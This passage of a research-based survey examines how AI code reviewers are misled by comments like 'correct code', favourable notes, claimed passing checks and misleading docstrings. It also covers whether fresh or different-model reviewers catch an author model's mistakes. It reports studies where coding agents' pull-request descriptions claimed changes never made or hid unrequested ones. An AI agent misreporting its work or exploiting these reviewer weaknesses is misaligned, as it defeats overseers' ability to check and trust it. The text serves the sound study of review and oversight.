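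Six models judged whether each program did its task. The table gives the results for four of them on Python. In each cell, the first figure is for correct programs and the second for incorrect ones. The top row shows the percentage judged correctly before any change, and the other rows show the difference from that baseline in percentage points. A fall in the first figure means the model rejected more correct programs, and a fall in the second means it accepted more incorrect ones.

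| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 84.7 / 63.1 | 79.7 / 63.5 | 64.2 / 80.7 | 49.0 / 83.5 |
| "Correct code" | +7.5 / −12.1 | +8.4 / −11.7 | +18.6 / −15.4 | +34.3 / −25.4 |
| Claimed expertise | −0.1 / −2.3 | +1.6 / −3.3 | −1.0 / +0.6 | −2.8 / 0.0 |
| Claimed inexperience | −5.1 / +7.9 | −3.7 / +4.3 | −11.0 / +6.1 | +0.5 / +1.4 |
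| Misleading task description | −24.2 / +19.4 | −10.9 / +13.0 | −15.5 / +4.8 | −24.5 / +9.5 |
| Renamed variables | +2.6 / −7.7 | +4.6 / −11.7 | +8.8 / −11.7 | +1.0 / −1.6 |
| Added complexity | −7.0 / +4.1 | +1.9 / −6.7 | −3.5 / −0.5 | −4.6 / −0.7 |

The words "correct code" made every model more likely to accept programs, whether or not they worked. Saying an expert wrote the code had little effect, but saying a beginner did made three of the four models noticeably stricter.

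The misleading descriptions did the most damage to judgments of correct programs. GPT-4o rejected about 40% of these programs, up from 15%. It had the real task description throughout, so it was giving considerable weight to comments that contradicted that description. However, these comments also contradicted the code, whereas the insurance docstring agrees with faulty code, a combination Moon and colleagues did not test. Their result makes it plausible that such a docstring would lead a reviewer to accept the fault, but doesn't show how often.

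Their case studies suggest that a comment can change the model's verdict without changing its analysis. One program had to calculate how many power strips would turn a single socket into a given number of sockets. It returned zero in some cases that needed one strip. The model identified this error and rejected the program. After the researchers added the comment "correct code", the model's analysis again found that the answer should logically be one, but the model accepted the program.

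In another case, misleading comments led the model to reject a correct formula that subtracted one and then added five. The model proposed adding four instead, which gives the same result.

### Notes attached to the work

An orchestrator may also tell the reviewer something about the work's origin or quality. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested the effect of such notes in *Bias in the Loop*. Their judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a coding problem. The researchers tried twelve kinds of bias, most of them notes favouring the first answer, across 5,352 pairs of answers covering code generation, code repair and unit tests.

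The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, often followed the note almost regardless of the code. On code generation without a note, it chose the correct answer 61.0% of the time when that answer came first and 44.3% when it came second. A note describing the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant changed these figures to 92.6% and 8.4%. Calling the first answer a "refined revision" had a similar effect. A note that the first answer was longer and more detailed pushed the model towards the second.

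The audit also included a GPT model of unspecified version. When the correct answer came first, describing it as refined raised the model's accuracy on code repair from 82.9% to 92.5%. Zhao and colleagues did not report the reverse order for this model, so the rise may reflect a preference for whichever answer is called refined. When the model chose between unit tests, attributing the correct test to a well-known model lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%, and mentioning the test's rich formatting and trivia lowered it to 61.0%.

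These figures may overstate the danger for an ordinary reviewer, who has to accept or reject one piece of work and may have no other version to compare it with. They still suggest that an orchestrator shouldn't introduce work to a reviewer as "the improved version".

### Do newer models resist?

Newer models seem less influenced by reputation, but some are still influenced by a report that the code has passed its checks. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find security vulnerabilities and changed only the information accompanying the code. The table shows results for five of the models on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code. A positive figure means the model found more vulnerabilities when the information was less reassuring.

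| Model | Junior developer instead of principal security engineer | "Did not pass" instead of "passed" pre-merge security checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 points | +21.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −0.5 |

The reported failure made Claude more likely to report a problem in any code, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Its false alarm rate on the 435 corrected versions rose by 12.9 percentage points, slightly more than its recall did.

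The author's reputation had little effect on Claude's results on average, but it didn't find all the same vulnerabilities under both attributions. It found 12 only when the code was attributed to a junior developer and 15 only when it was attributed to a senior engineer. Some of these differences may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) added false claims of security to the comments in 100 vulnerable programs. Detection rates for eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

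The kind of fault and the newer models probably explain much of the contrast with Moon and colleagues. A program that lets an attacker alter a database query is vulnerable regardless of its comments, and a model can recognise the pattern. The 365-day year is a fault only because of the requirement, so a comment that misstates the requirement can make the code look right. Similarly, Shahriar and colleagues found that the author's reputation had, on average, about twice as much effect on vulnerabilities that require reasoning about the program as on those with a recognisable pattern.

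Thornton also contrasts the result with *CodeCrash*, a benchmark in which misleading text in code lowered models' performance on general reasoning about programs by an average of 23.2%. A reviewer that resists false security comments may therefore still be misled by a wrong docstring.

### Tests delivered with the code

"All tests pass" is the same kind of information as "passed the pre-merge checks", but it is weaker evidence when the builder wrote the tests. For the insurance function, the builder might check that 365 days of a $730 policy cost $730. A name such as `test_full_year` suggests that this passing test covers any full year, but it doesn't cover leap years. If the builder added a leap-year test, its expected value might come from the faulty code, so that the test would require $367 for 183 days.

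Zietsman constructs an example of the first problem. An agent writes a function that splits a list into pages, along with tests for two of the pages. A reviewer who sees the code and the passing tests has no sign that an important case is missing.

A reviewer with the specification can check the tests' expected values against it. An expected value is more precise than most comments, so it is easier to check. For example, the reviewer can work out the price of 183 days from the specification and compare it with the test's $367. To limit the influence of the builder's answer, the orchestrator could first show the reviewer only the test's inputs and ask for the expected results. The reviewer should also look for requirements that no test covers, since checking the existing tests will not reveal them.

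### Descriptions of the change

A commit message or pull request description can mislead by describing changes the code does not contain. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests written by five agents. An automatic score flagged 1.7% of them for descriptions that clearly did not match the changes. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

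The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the code. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was that the agent described a change it never made, which could lead a reviewer to mark a requirement as met when it isn't. In another 22.0%, the main problem was that the description left out significant changes, which could hide work that nobody requested.

The score detected only 55% of the mismatches that people had identified in a validation sample, so the true rate may be higher. Still, most descriptions probably match the code reasonably well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were about as similar in meaning to their changes as people's were. But a description can match the code and still be wrong about the requirement. For example, "Calculate premiums using the standard 365-day year" would accurately summarize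 the faulty insurance function.

Deliberately misleading descriptions can sway automated reviewers. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the descriptions restored detection in all affected cases.

### What stripping comments costs

Automatically deleting every comment and docstring before the review would remove the misleading explanation from the insurance function, but it would also remove real requirements that appear in comments. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function whose only line is `return sorted(list)`. The function is correct if the list should be in case-sensitive order and faulty if capital letters should make no difference. If only a comment records which order the customer wanted, deleting it makes the fault impossible to identify.

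One experiment suggests that comments can help models repair bugs. Researchers trained two small models on Java functions, with and without comments, and counted how often each model reproduced the developers' fix exactly. With comments in both training and testing, the rate rose from 3.26% to 9.80% for one model and from 5.57% to 12.77% for the other. With comments only in testing, the rates rose less, to 3.73% and 7.90%.

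These comments were unusually good because Vitale and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write them from the corrected code. Comments based on the faulty version might have repeated its errors, but comments based on the corrected one may have revealed part of the repair. The experiment shows the value of accurate comments and didn't test those written by a mistaken builder. It also measured repair rather than review, in models far smaller than those that now review code.

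In Thornton's review experiments, the weaker models detected fewer vulnerabilities when comments were deleted, apparently because they lost useful context. Giving reviewers the findings of conventional security scanners worked best of the four defences Thornton tried. It recovered 47% of the vulnerabilities that models had originally missed. That test favoured the scanners, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that they could detect every vulnerability in the set.

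### Delete, rewrite or check

A team can delete the comments, rewrite them in neutral terms, as Zietsman did, or keep them and have the reviewer check each one as a claim.

| Approach | "Based on the standard 365-day year" | "Sort names without regard to capitals" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the excuse for the bug | Removes a possible requirement | Loses useful context |
| Rewrite neutrally | Leaves "Return the premium for the days covered" | Depends on whether the rewriter recognises a requirement | Someone must decide what is neutral |
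| Check as a claim | Exposes the conflict with the specification | Shows that the code does something else | Takes longer and exposes the reviewer to the author's framing |

Neutral rewriting worked for Zietsman partly because there were only five functions and Zietsman knew where the bugs were. In ordinary work, a model would have to rewrite the comments without being told which phrase contained the mistake. It might keep "365-day year" as a harmless detail, or remove a phrase that came from the customer.

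Variable names are even harder to neutralise. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, random names tended to make judges more lenient. When they examined Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python more closely, even two-letter random names had this effect, and longer names strengthened it. Replacing `true_pressure` with a meaningless string could therefore introduce a new bias while making the code harder to follow. A plain name such as `average_pressure` would be better, but whoever chooses it must understand what the variable contains.

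Checking comments as claims keeps the most information. The reviewer lists the claims in each comment, looks for them in the specification, and then reads or runs the code to see whether they hold. The reviewer can ignore praise such as "robust and well tested" because it contains nothing specific to check. The reviewer in Luo and colleagues' study worked this way when it tested an agent's statement about custom conversion functions and found it false. Gong and colleagues recommend similar automatic checks for pull request descriptions.

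Telling a model to be careful may not be enough. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases from the task description before judging the code. Misleading descriptions then lowered its accuracy on correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. But the "correct code" comment still made it miss more faulty programs, lowering its accuracy on them by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. Its overall accuracy on unaltered programs also fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The model only reasoned about what the tests would do. Running them would have given it evidence that didn't depend on its own reading of the code.

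For work where a missed fault would have serious consequences, a team could combine deleting comments with checking them. The reviewer would first compare the specification with a copy of the code without comments and record its findings. It would then receive the comments and check each claim, but could not withdraw an earlier finding just because a comment explains the code. This resembles Sion and April's rule that a verifier must finalize its first tests before it sees the code. If a comment contains a requirement that the specification lacks, such as ignoring capitalization when sorting, the reviewer should ask the customer whether the requirement is real.

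## Whether a fresh instance of the author model is an independent reviewer

A fresh instance of the author model has independence of context because it carries over nothing from the builder's conversation. Independence of error is a separate property, meaning that a mistake by one party doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The fresh instance runs on the same trained weights as the builder, so a misconception from training will affect both.

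Suppose the pump's sensor reports pounds per square inch (psi), and the model has wrongly learned that one bar is 20 psi, when it is about 14.5. The model sets the 50-bar limit at 1,000 psi, so the pump keeps running until the pressure is nearly 70 bar. A new session has no record of how the author chose 1,000, but it may still make the same conversion error and approve the code.

Starting afresh helps with the self-correction blind spot, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

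### What shared mistakes cost

Say the author gets a case wrong with probability p, and the reviewer misjudges a case with the same probability. If r is the correlation between their mistakes, both get the case wrong with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both are wrong if their mistakes are independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often they are wrong together than they would be if their mistakes were independent. When both have the same error rate p, the covariance is their correlation times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome.

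With p = 0.3, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the author's mistakes that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | None |

At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer is still right in 70% of all cases but catches only 35% of the author's mistakes. A team that tests its reviewer on defects from other sources could therefore expect it to catch twice as many of the author's mistakes as it will.

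By the same arithmetic, a weaker reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the author's would still catch more than the correlated reviewer as long as it missed fewer than 65% of the author's mistakes.

Nobody appears to have measured r for a model reviewing its own natural mistakes. The closest research is on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Voting works best if the programs fail independently.

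### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

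The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

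About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the specification required. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of the same inputs.

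Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity in the specification caused any of the shared faults. They had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its unclear passages. The students' shared training did not explain much either, since the same faults appeared at both universities. When the researchers asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave similar answers.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a reason not to generalise from the size of the effect. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition often doesn't change the output. The inputs that expose such an error in one program also tend to expose errors in the others. Bishop therefore suspects the launch program is close to a worst case. In a later flight control experiment with better programs and fewer shared faults, an average group of three was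 about 13 times more reliable than a single program.

### Why hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together when their authors have no contact. Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose code would fail on a particular input. If we pick two programmers at random, both their programs fail on that input with probability θ². Across all inputs, the rate of joint failure is the average of θ², and

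average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate expected under independence, so the excess equals the variance in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a quarter of cases are hard, and that 90% of programmers get each hard case wrong but only 10% get each of the others wrong. The average error rate is 30%, as before, but two programmers are both wrong in 21% of cases instead of 9%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. Neither programmer has influenced the other, so hiding one's work from the other would not reduce the correlation.

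The same reasoning applies to sessions of one model if θ is the share of sessions that get a case wrong. A model that always made the same mistakes would have a θ of zero or one for every case, and the correlation would be 1. Claude came close to this in Zietsman's last experiment, where it got the same result on each planted bug in all five runs.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe this pattern. In the example above, a second programmer catches 90% of the first one's mistakes on easy cases but only 10% on hard ones. A single figure of 0.57 doesn't show that the review is weakest on the hard cases, where the author most needs it.

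### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screening, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language or the agent system did not remove the overlap. In 81 of the 146 comparable pairs of faulty programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

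Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification clearly requires a program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but the geometry is easy to get wrong. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (5, 0.1) and (10, 0), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 125.

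Ambiguity played a smaller part. The specification left open which of two equivalent methods to use for comparing angles, and limited precision made them give different answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson had attributed a similar mistake to the students' poor grasp of numerical analysis, so whether a requirement is hard or ambiguous is partly a matter of judgment.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of individual programs.

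The fall in the average overstates how much voting usually helped. One program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173 failures. The median was zero both with and without voting, and the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419. Voting protected against one unusually bad program much better than against the common geometrical mistake.

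None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. A team that knew this in advance could have used one of them and skipped the voting.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026), found the same weakness. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of faulty solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

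The researchers also calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent, and what share of that gain it achieved:

| Source of the programs | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

Mixing models helped most. The prompts made little difference, even though one asked for unconventional solutions. This suggests that telling a fresh instance to think differently may not make it independent, although the prompts were for writing code, not reviewing it.

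Programs that failed on different inputs sometimes had the same fault. In one problem, 34 partly correct solutions showed 16 patterns of failure, but most used the overall dimensions of a grid where they needed to examine its layout. Counting failure patterns can therefore make a group of programs look more diverse than it is.

Even the best mixed pair did not beat the best single model. Groups drawn from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS solved 97% of their problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Most of the models were small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

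### From writing programs to reviewing them

Reviewing a program is a different task from writing a second one. An author may use the wrong circle without thinking, yet see the problem when asked whether the calculation works for three points almost in a line. If recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it, the reviewer's errors will overlap less with the author's. But a reviewer also reads the author's solution, which the students in 1986 never did, and may make the same error because the solution looks plausible. The correlation could be lower or higher than in the programming experiments, so it would be wrong to use their figures in the formula.

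The reasoning about difficulty does apply to finding faults in one program, as in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000). Each method has some probability of missing each fault. If a team applies the same method twice, the faults that survive the first round are mostly those the method is likely to miss, so the second round finds fewer than it would if the two rounds were independent.

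Two different methods don't necessarily have this problem. If one is good at finding the faults that the other misses, together they can find more faults than they would if their misses were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling. Some students learned to check code by reading it and others learned to test it, and each then examined two programs with eight planted faults apiece. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the code checkers missed. For another fault, the checkers did much worse than the testers. From these rates, the researchers calculated the share of faults that two people would leave behind:

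| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although testers did worse than checkers on average. On the second program, the mixed pair also did better than independence would predict. These pair results are calculated from individual results because the students did not work in pairs, and 16 planted faults are a small sample.

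Two fresh instances with the same instructions resemble two code checkers. A team might gain more by having one instance read the code and another test it, even if both run the same model. But the human checkers and testers were different people, whereas two instances of one model may share a misunderstanding of the requirement. A model that gets the pressure conversion wrong could write a test that passes only if the pump stops at 1,000.

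### Whether models go easy on their own work

A fresh instance might also be too lenient because the work resembles its own. As Song notes, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models favour text they generated themselves. This bias differs from sharing the author's mistakes, since a reviewer could detect a fault and still rate the work too highly.

Such favouritism is hard to measure because a model's own answer may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the model's score for its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of the answer's quality. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses test results as the standard for code. It scores both the judge's verdict and the test result as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The average difference between them shows whether the judge is too generous to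 a given author. An average of zero doesn't mean the judge is accurate, because accepting three faulty programs and rejecting three correct ones would cancel out.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that models judge answers less accurately on tasks they do badly themselves. A model that can't solve a problem may therefore accept its own wrong answer out of ignorance rather than favouritism. The team is left with a faulty program either way, but the remedies differ. Disguising the author might prevent favouritism, while overcoming ignorance requires a reviewer that knows things the author model doesn't.

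For code, favouritism seems to depend mostly on style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose between its own solutions to short Python tasks and DeepSeek's, without being told who wrote them. It picked its own 75% of the time, but Gemini also picked Claude's solutions 63% of the time, and DeepSeek 64%. Claude documents its code more fully, which the other judges also favoured. The gap of about 12 points between Claude and the other judges disappeared when the researchers gave all the code the same surface style. DeepSeek, which writes tersely, preferred the other model's code in every pairing.

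Switching to a related model may not remove a judge's preference for its own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge descriptions of images. All of them showed some preference for their own descriptions, and in nine of twelve comparisons between different Qwen models, the judge favoured the other Qwen model's descriptions. Image descriptions are very different from code, however. On this evidence, favouritism is a smaller concern for specification-only review than shared mistakes, and neutral formatting may remove much of it.

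### A reviewer from another company

Song's study of 150 planted errors in work by Claude Opus 4.6 provides the most direct evidence on changing the reviewer. Besides the Claude reviewers, Song used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the cheaper, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each pair of reviews, Song divided the number of errors that both found by the number that at least one found.

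| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two fresh Claude sessions with only the artifact | 52.2% |
| One of these and a Claude review in the original session | 59.9% |
| One of these and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| One of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Removing the conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude found. A fresh review overlapped with a same-session review at least as much as with another fresh review. Changing the model lowered the overlap to between 37% and 46%. Some of this drop may reflect differences in how many errors each model finds, since Gemini Flash found only about a fifth of the errors.

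Two sessions of the same model found somewhat different errors, so a second fresh review has some value. In the first run, two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. All four reviews had only the artifact. The 14-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22 points).

But GPT-5.4 was also a better reviewer of this material. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the advantage shrank to 4.1 points and could be due to chance. The gain may therefore come from using a more capable model rather than a different one. The headline figures also come from a favourable run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found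 30.0% to 42.7%.

Song's counts also show that the two companies' models did not miss errors independently. The Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 together, but they found 85. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their misses. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

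An attempt to check the main result on older data, which recorded whether models noticed errors in each other's answers, was inconclusive. Mixed pairs found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than pairs of reviews by the answering model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The value of an outside reviewer may depend on the kind of work. On code, fresh Claude instances scored higher than every outside model, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 given the original request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more errors but raised more false alarms. On technical tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they do not support a rule that a different model always reviews code better.

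Outside reviewers also bring their own misconceptions. Using a keyword search, Song classified 9.4% of these reviewers' false alarms as caused by the reviewer's training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist. An orchestrator that trusted such a report might remove working code.

Song also compared outside reviewers with and without the original request. Withholding it changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini Pro and +3.0 for Gemini Flash, though Flash's gain falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. Song suggests that reviewers look harder at the work when they don't have the request, but did not test whether the changes were due to chance. These results are too weak to justify hiding the specification, especially since the planted errors did not depend on it.

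Choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

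Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in ways less like the others. The two studies measured different things. A multiple-choice question may have one plausible wrong answer that every good model picks, whereas weak programmers of all kinds may make the same basic errors that strong ones avoid. It is unclear which pattern applies to reviewing, so a team can't assume that two leading models will complement each other.

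None of these studies compared how often a reviewer catches its own model's natural mistakes with how often it catches another model's. Song's errors were planted, and the overlap figures compare reviewers with each other, not with the author model. A proper experiment would have several models write code from the same specifications, with no planted errors, and have every model review all the code in fresh sessions. If reviewers caught fewer of their own model's mistakes than their general ability predicted, the shortfall would show how much sharing weights with the author model reduces detection.

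Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers can't assume redundant programs are independent and have to assess how dependent they actually are. A development team can do this on a small scale by saving defects that its builder introduced and that were found only later. It can then run each candidate reviewer on the original code, along with some correct code to count false rejections. To avoid biasing the comparison against the current reviewer, the collection should include defects it caught as well as those it missed.

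## Tests written from requirements by agents that never see the code

A reviewer who reads the builder's code can adopt the builder's mistakes, even in a fresh session. An agent that writes tests from the requirements alone avoids this because it has seen nothing the builder made. It decides independently what the program should do, and running its tests shows whether the program does it. But it may share a misconception with the builder, such as a wrong pressure conversion, and some of its tests will be wrong.

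### The oracle problem

A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but it has no general way to determine the correct result for each one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Older test generators such as EvoSuite avoid it by running the program, recording what it does, and writing tests that check that it still does the same thing. These tests are useful for regression testing, which checks that a later change hasn't altered existing behaviour. But they treat the current code as correct, so they can't reveal a fault already in the program's logic.

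Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Consensus*, give an example that shows the difference. A function must square each number whose position in a list is a multiple of 3, cube each number whose position is a multiple of 4 but not of 3, leave the others alone, and return the sum. Positions start at zero. Translated from Java into Python, the faulty code is:

```python
def sum_squares(numbers):
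    total = 0
    for i, n in enumerate(numbers):
        if i % 3 == 0:
            total += n ** 2
        elif i % 4 == 0 and i % 3 == 0:
            total += n ** 3
        else:
            total += n
    return total
```

The second condition should be `i % 3 != 0`. The first branch already handles every multiple of 3, so the function currently never cubes anything.

In the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, the 2 is at position 4, so the function should cube it and return 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 8 = 12. The faulty code leaves the 2 unchanged and returns 6.

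```python
# Derived from the code
assert sum_squares([1, 1, 1, 1, 2]) == 6

# Derived from the requirement
assert sum_squares([1, 1, 1, 1, 2]) == 12
```

The first test passes now and the second fails, but repairing the function will reverse both results. Both tests use the same input and run the same lines of code, so code coverage can't distinguish them.

### Cleanroom software engineering

Human teams have separated testing from coding this way before. In Cleanroom software engineering, which Harlan Mills and colleagues developed at IBM, programmers checked their code by reading and reasoning about it, without running it. A separate team then tested the program against the specification, using inputs chosen to represent how people would use it.

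Selby, Basili and Baker published an experiment on the method in 1987. Fifteen teams of three developed the same system, ten with Cleanroom and five with a more traditional approach. The Cleanroom teams' programs met the requirements more completely and passed a higher share of tests based on expected use. All ten Cleanroom teams made their scheduled deliveries, compared with two of the other five.

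This study of fifteen teams has a stronger design than the NASA-funded comparison of one group with IV&V and one without. But Cleanroom changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the separate testers. Some of it may have come from programmers writing more carefully because they couldn't run their code.

### How a fault gets into its own test

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) provided early evidence on models. It gave four models Java code, sometimes with a planted bug, and asked whether a test's expected result was correct. The models tended to follow what the code did rather than what it was meant to do, and in some conditions they were right less than half the time. They were somewhat better at writing expected results than at judging existing ones. All four models, which included GPT-3.5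 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, examined what happens when a model writes the tests after the code. They had five models solve programming tasks from three benchmarks, ten times per task. From the solutions that gave wrong answers, they discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. Models then wrote tests for these solutions. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

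Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate dropped from its rate with only the description.

| Model | Description and code in a fresh session | Same session that produced the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.1 | −10.6 |
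| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −15.2 | −13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −18.2 | −17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.9 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −10.7 | −7.9 |

The losses in the two columns are similar, so a fresh session did little or nothing to prevent them once the model could see the code. Hiding the code matters more than hiding the conversation, at least when writing tests.

The models also seem to have relied on the code once they had it. Adding the description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 points on average. Asking the models to reason step by step, summarise the code first, or check their own tests did not restore the lost detection. The difference wasn't due to the number of tests either. When it had to check its work, Claude wrote almost twice as many tests but detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

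This is probably because the models given the code wrote the wrong expected results into their tests. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, whatever result the test expected. In many cases, tests written from the description did this less often than the others but detected more faults. The models given the code often tested the right case but wrote down the wrong answer, like the 6 in the example above.

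Models had made these mistakes themselves, so the study is more relevant to agents than experiments with planted errors. But even the better method missed three quarters of the mistakes. The researchers had selected difficult faults, so it might catch a larger share in ordinary work. They did not report how often the tests rejected correct programs, which a team would need to know before letting such tests block a release.

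On one benchmark, tests written from three kinds of vaguer description still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code. The tasks were short and mostly self-contained, however, and a vague requirement for a large system may leave out far more.

### What becomes of the faulty tests

A test that expects a wrong result can outlast the conversation that produced it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. They gave the model the old code and the faulty new code, but not the correct version.

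| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests that required the faulty behaviour | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Generated tests that revealed the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Generated tests that passed with and without the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Generated tests that failed with and without the fault | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
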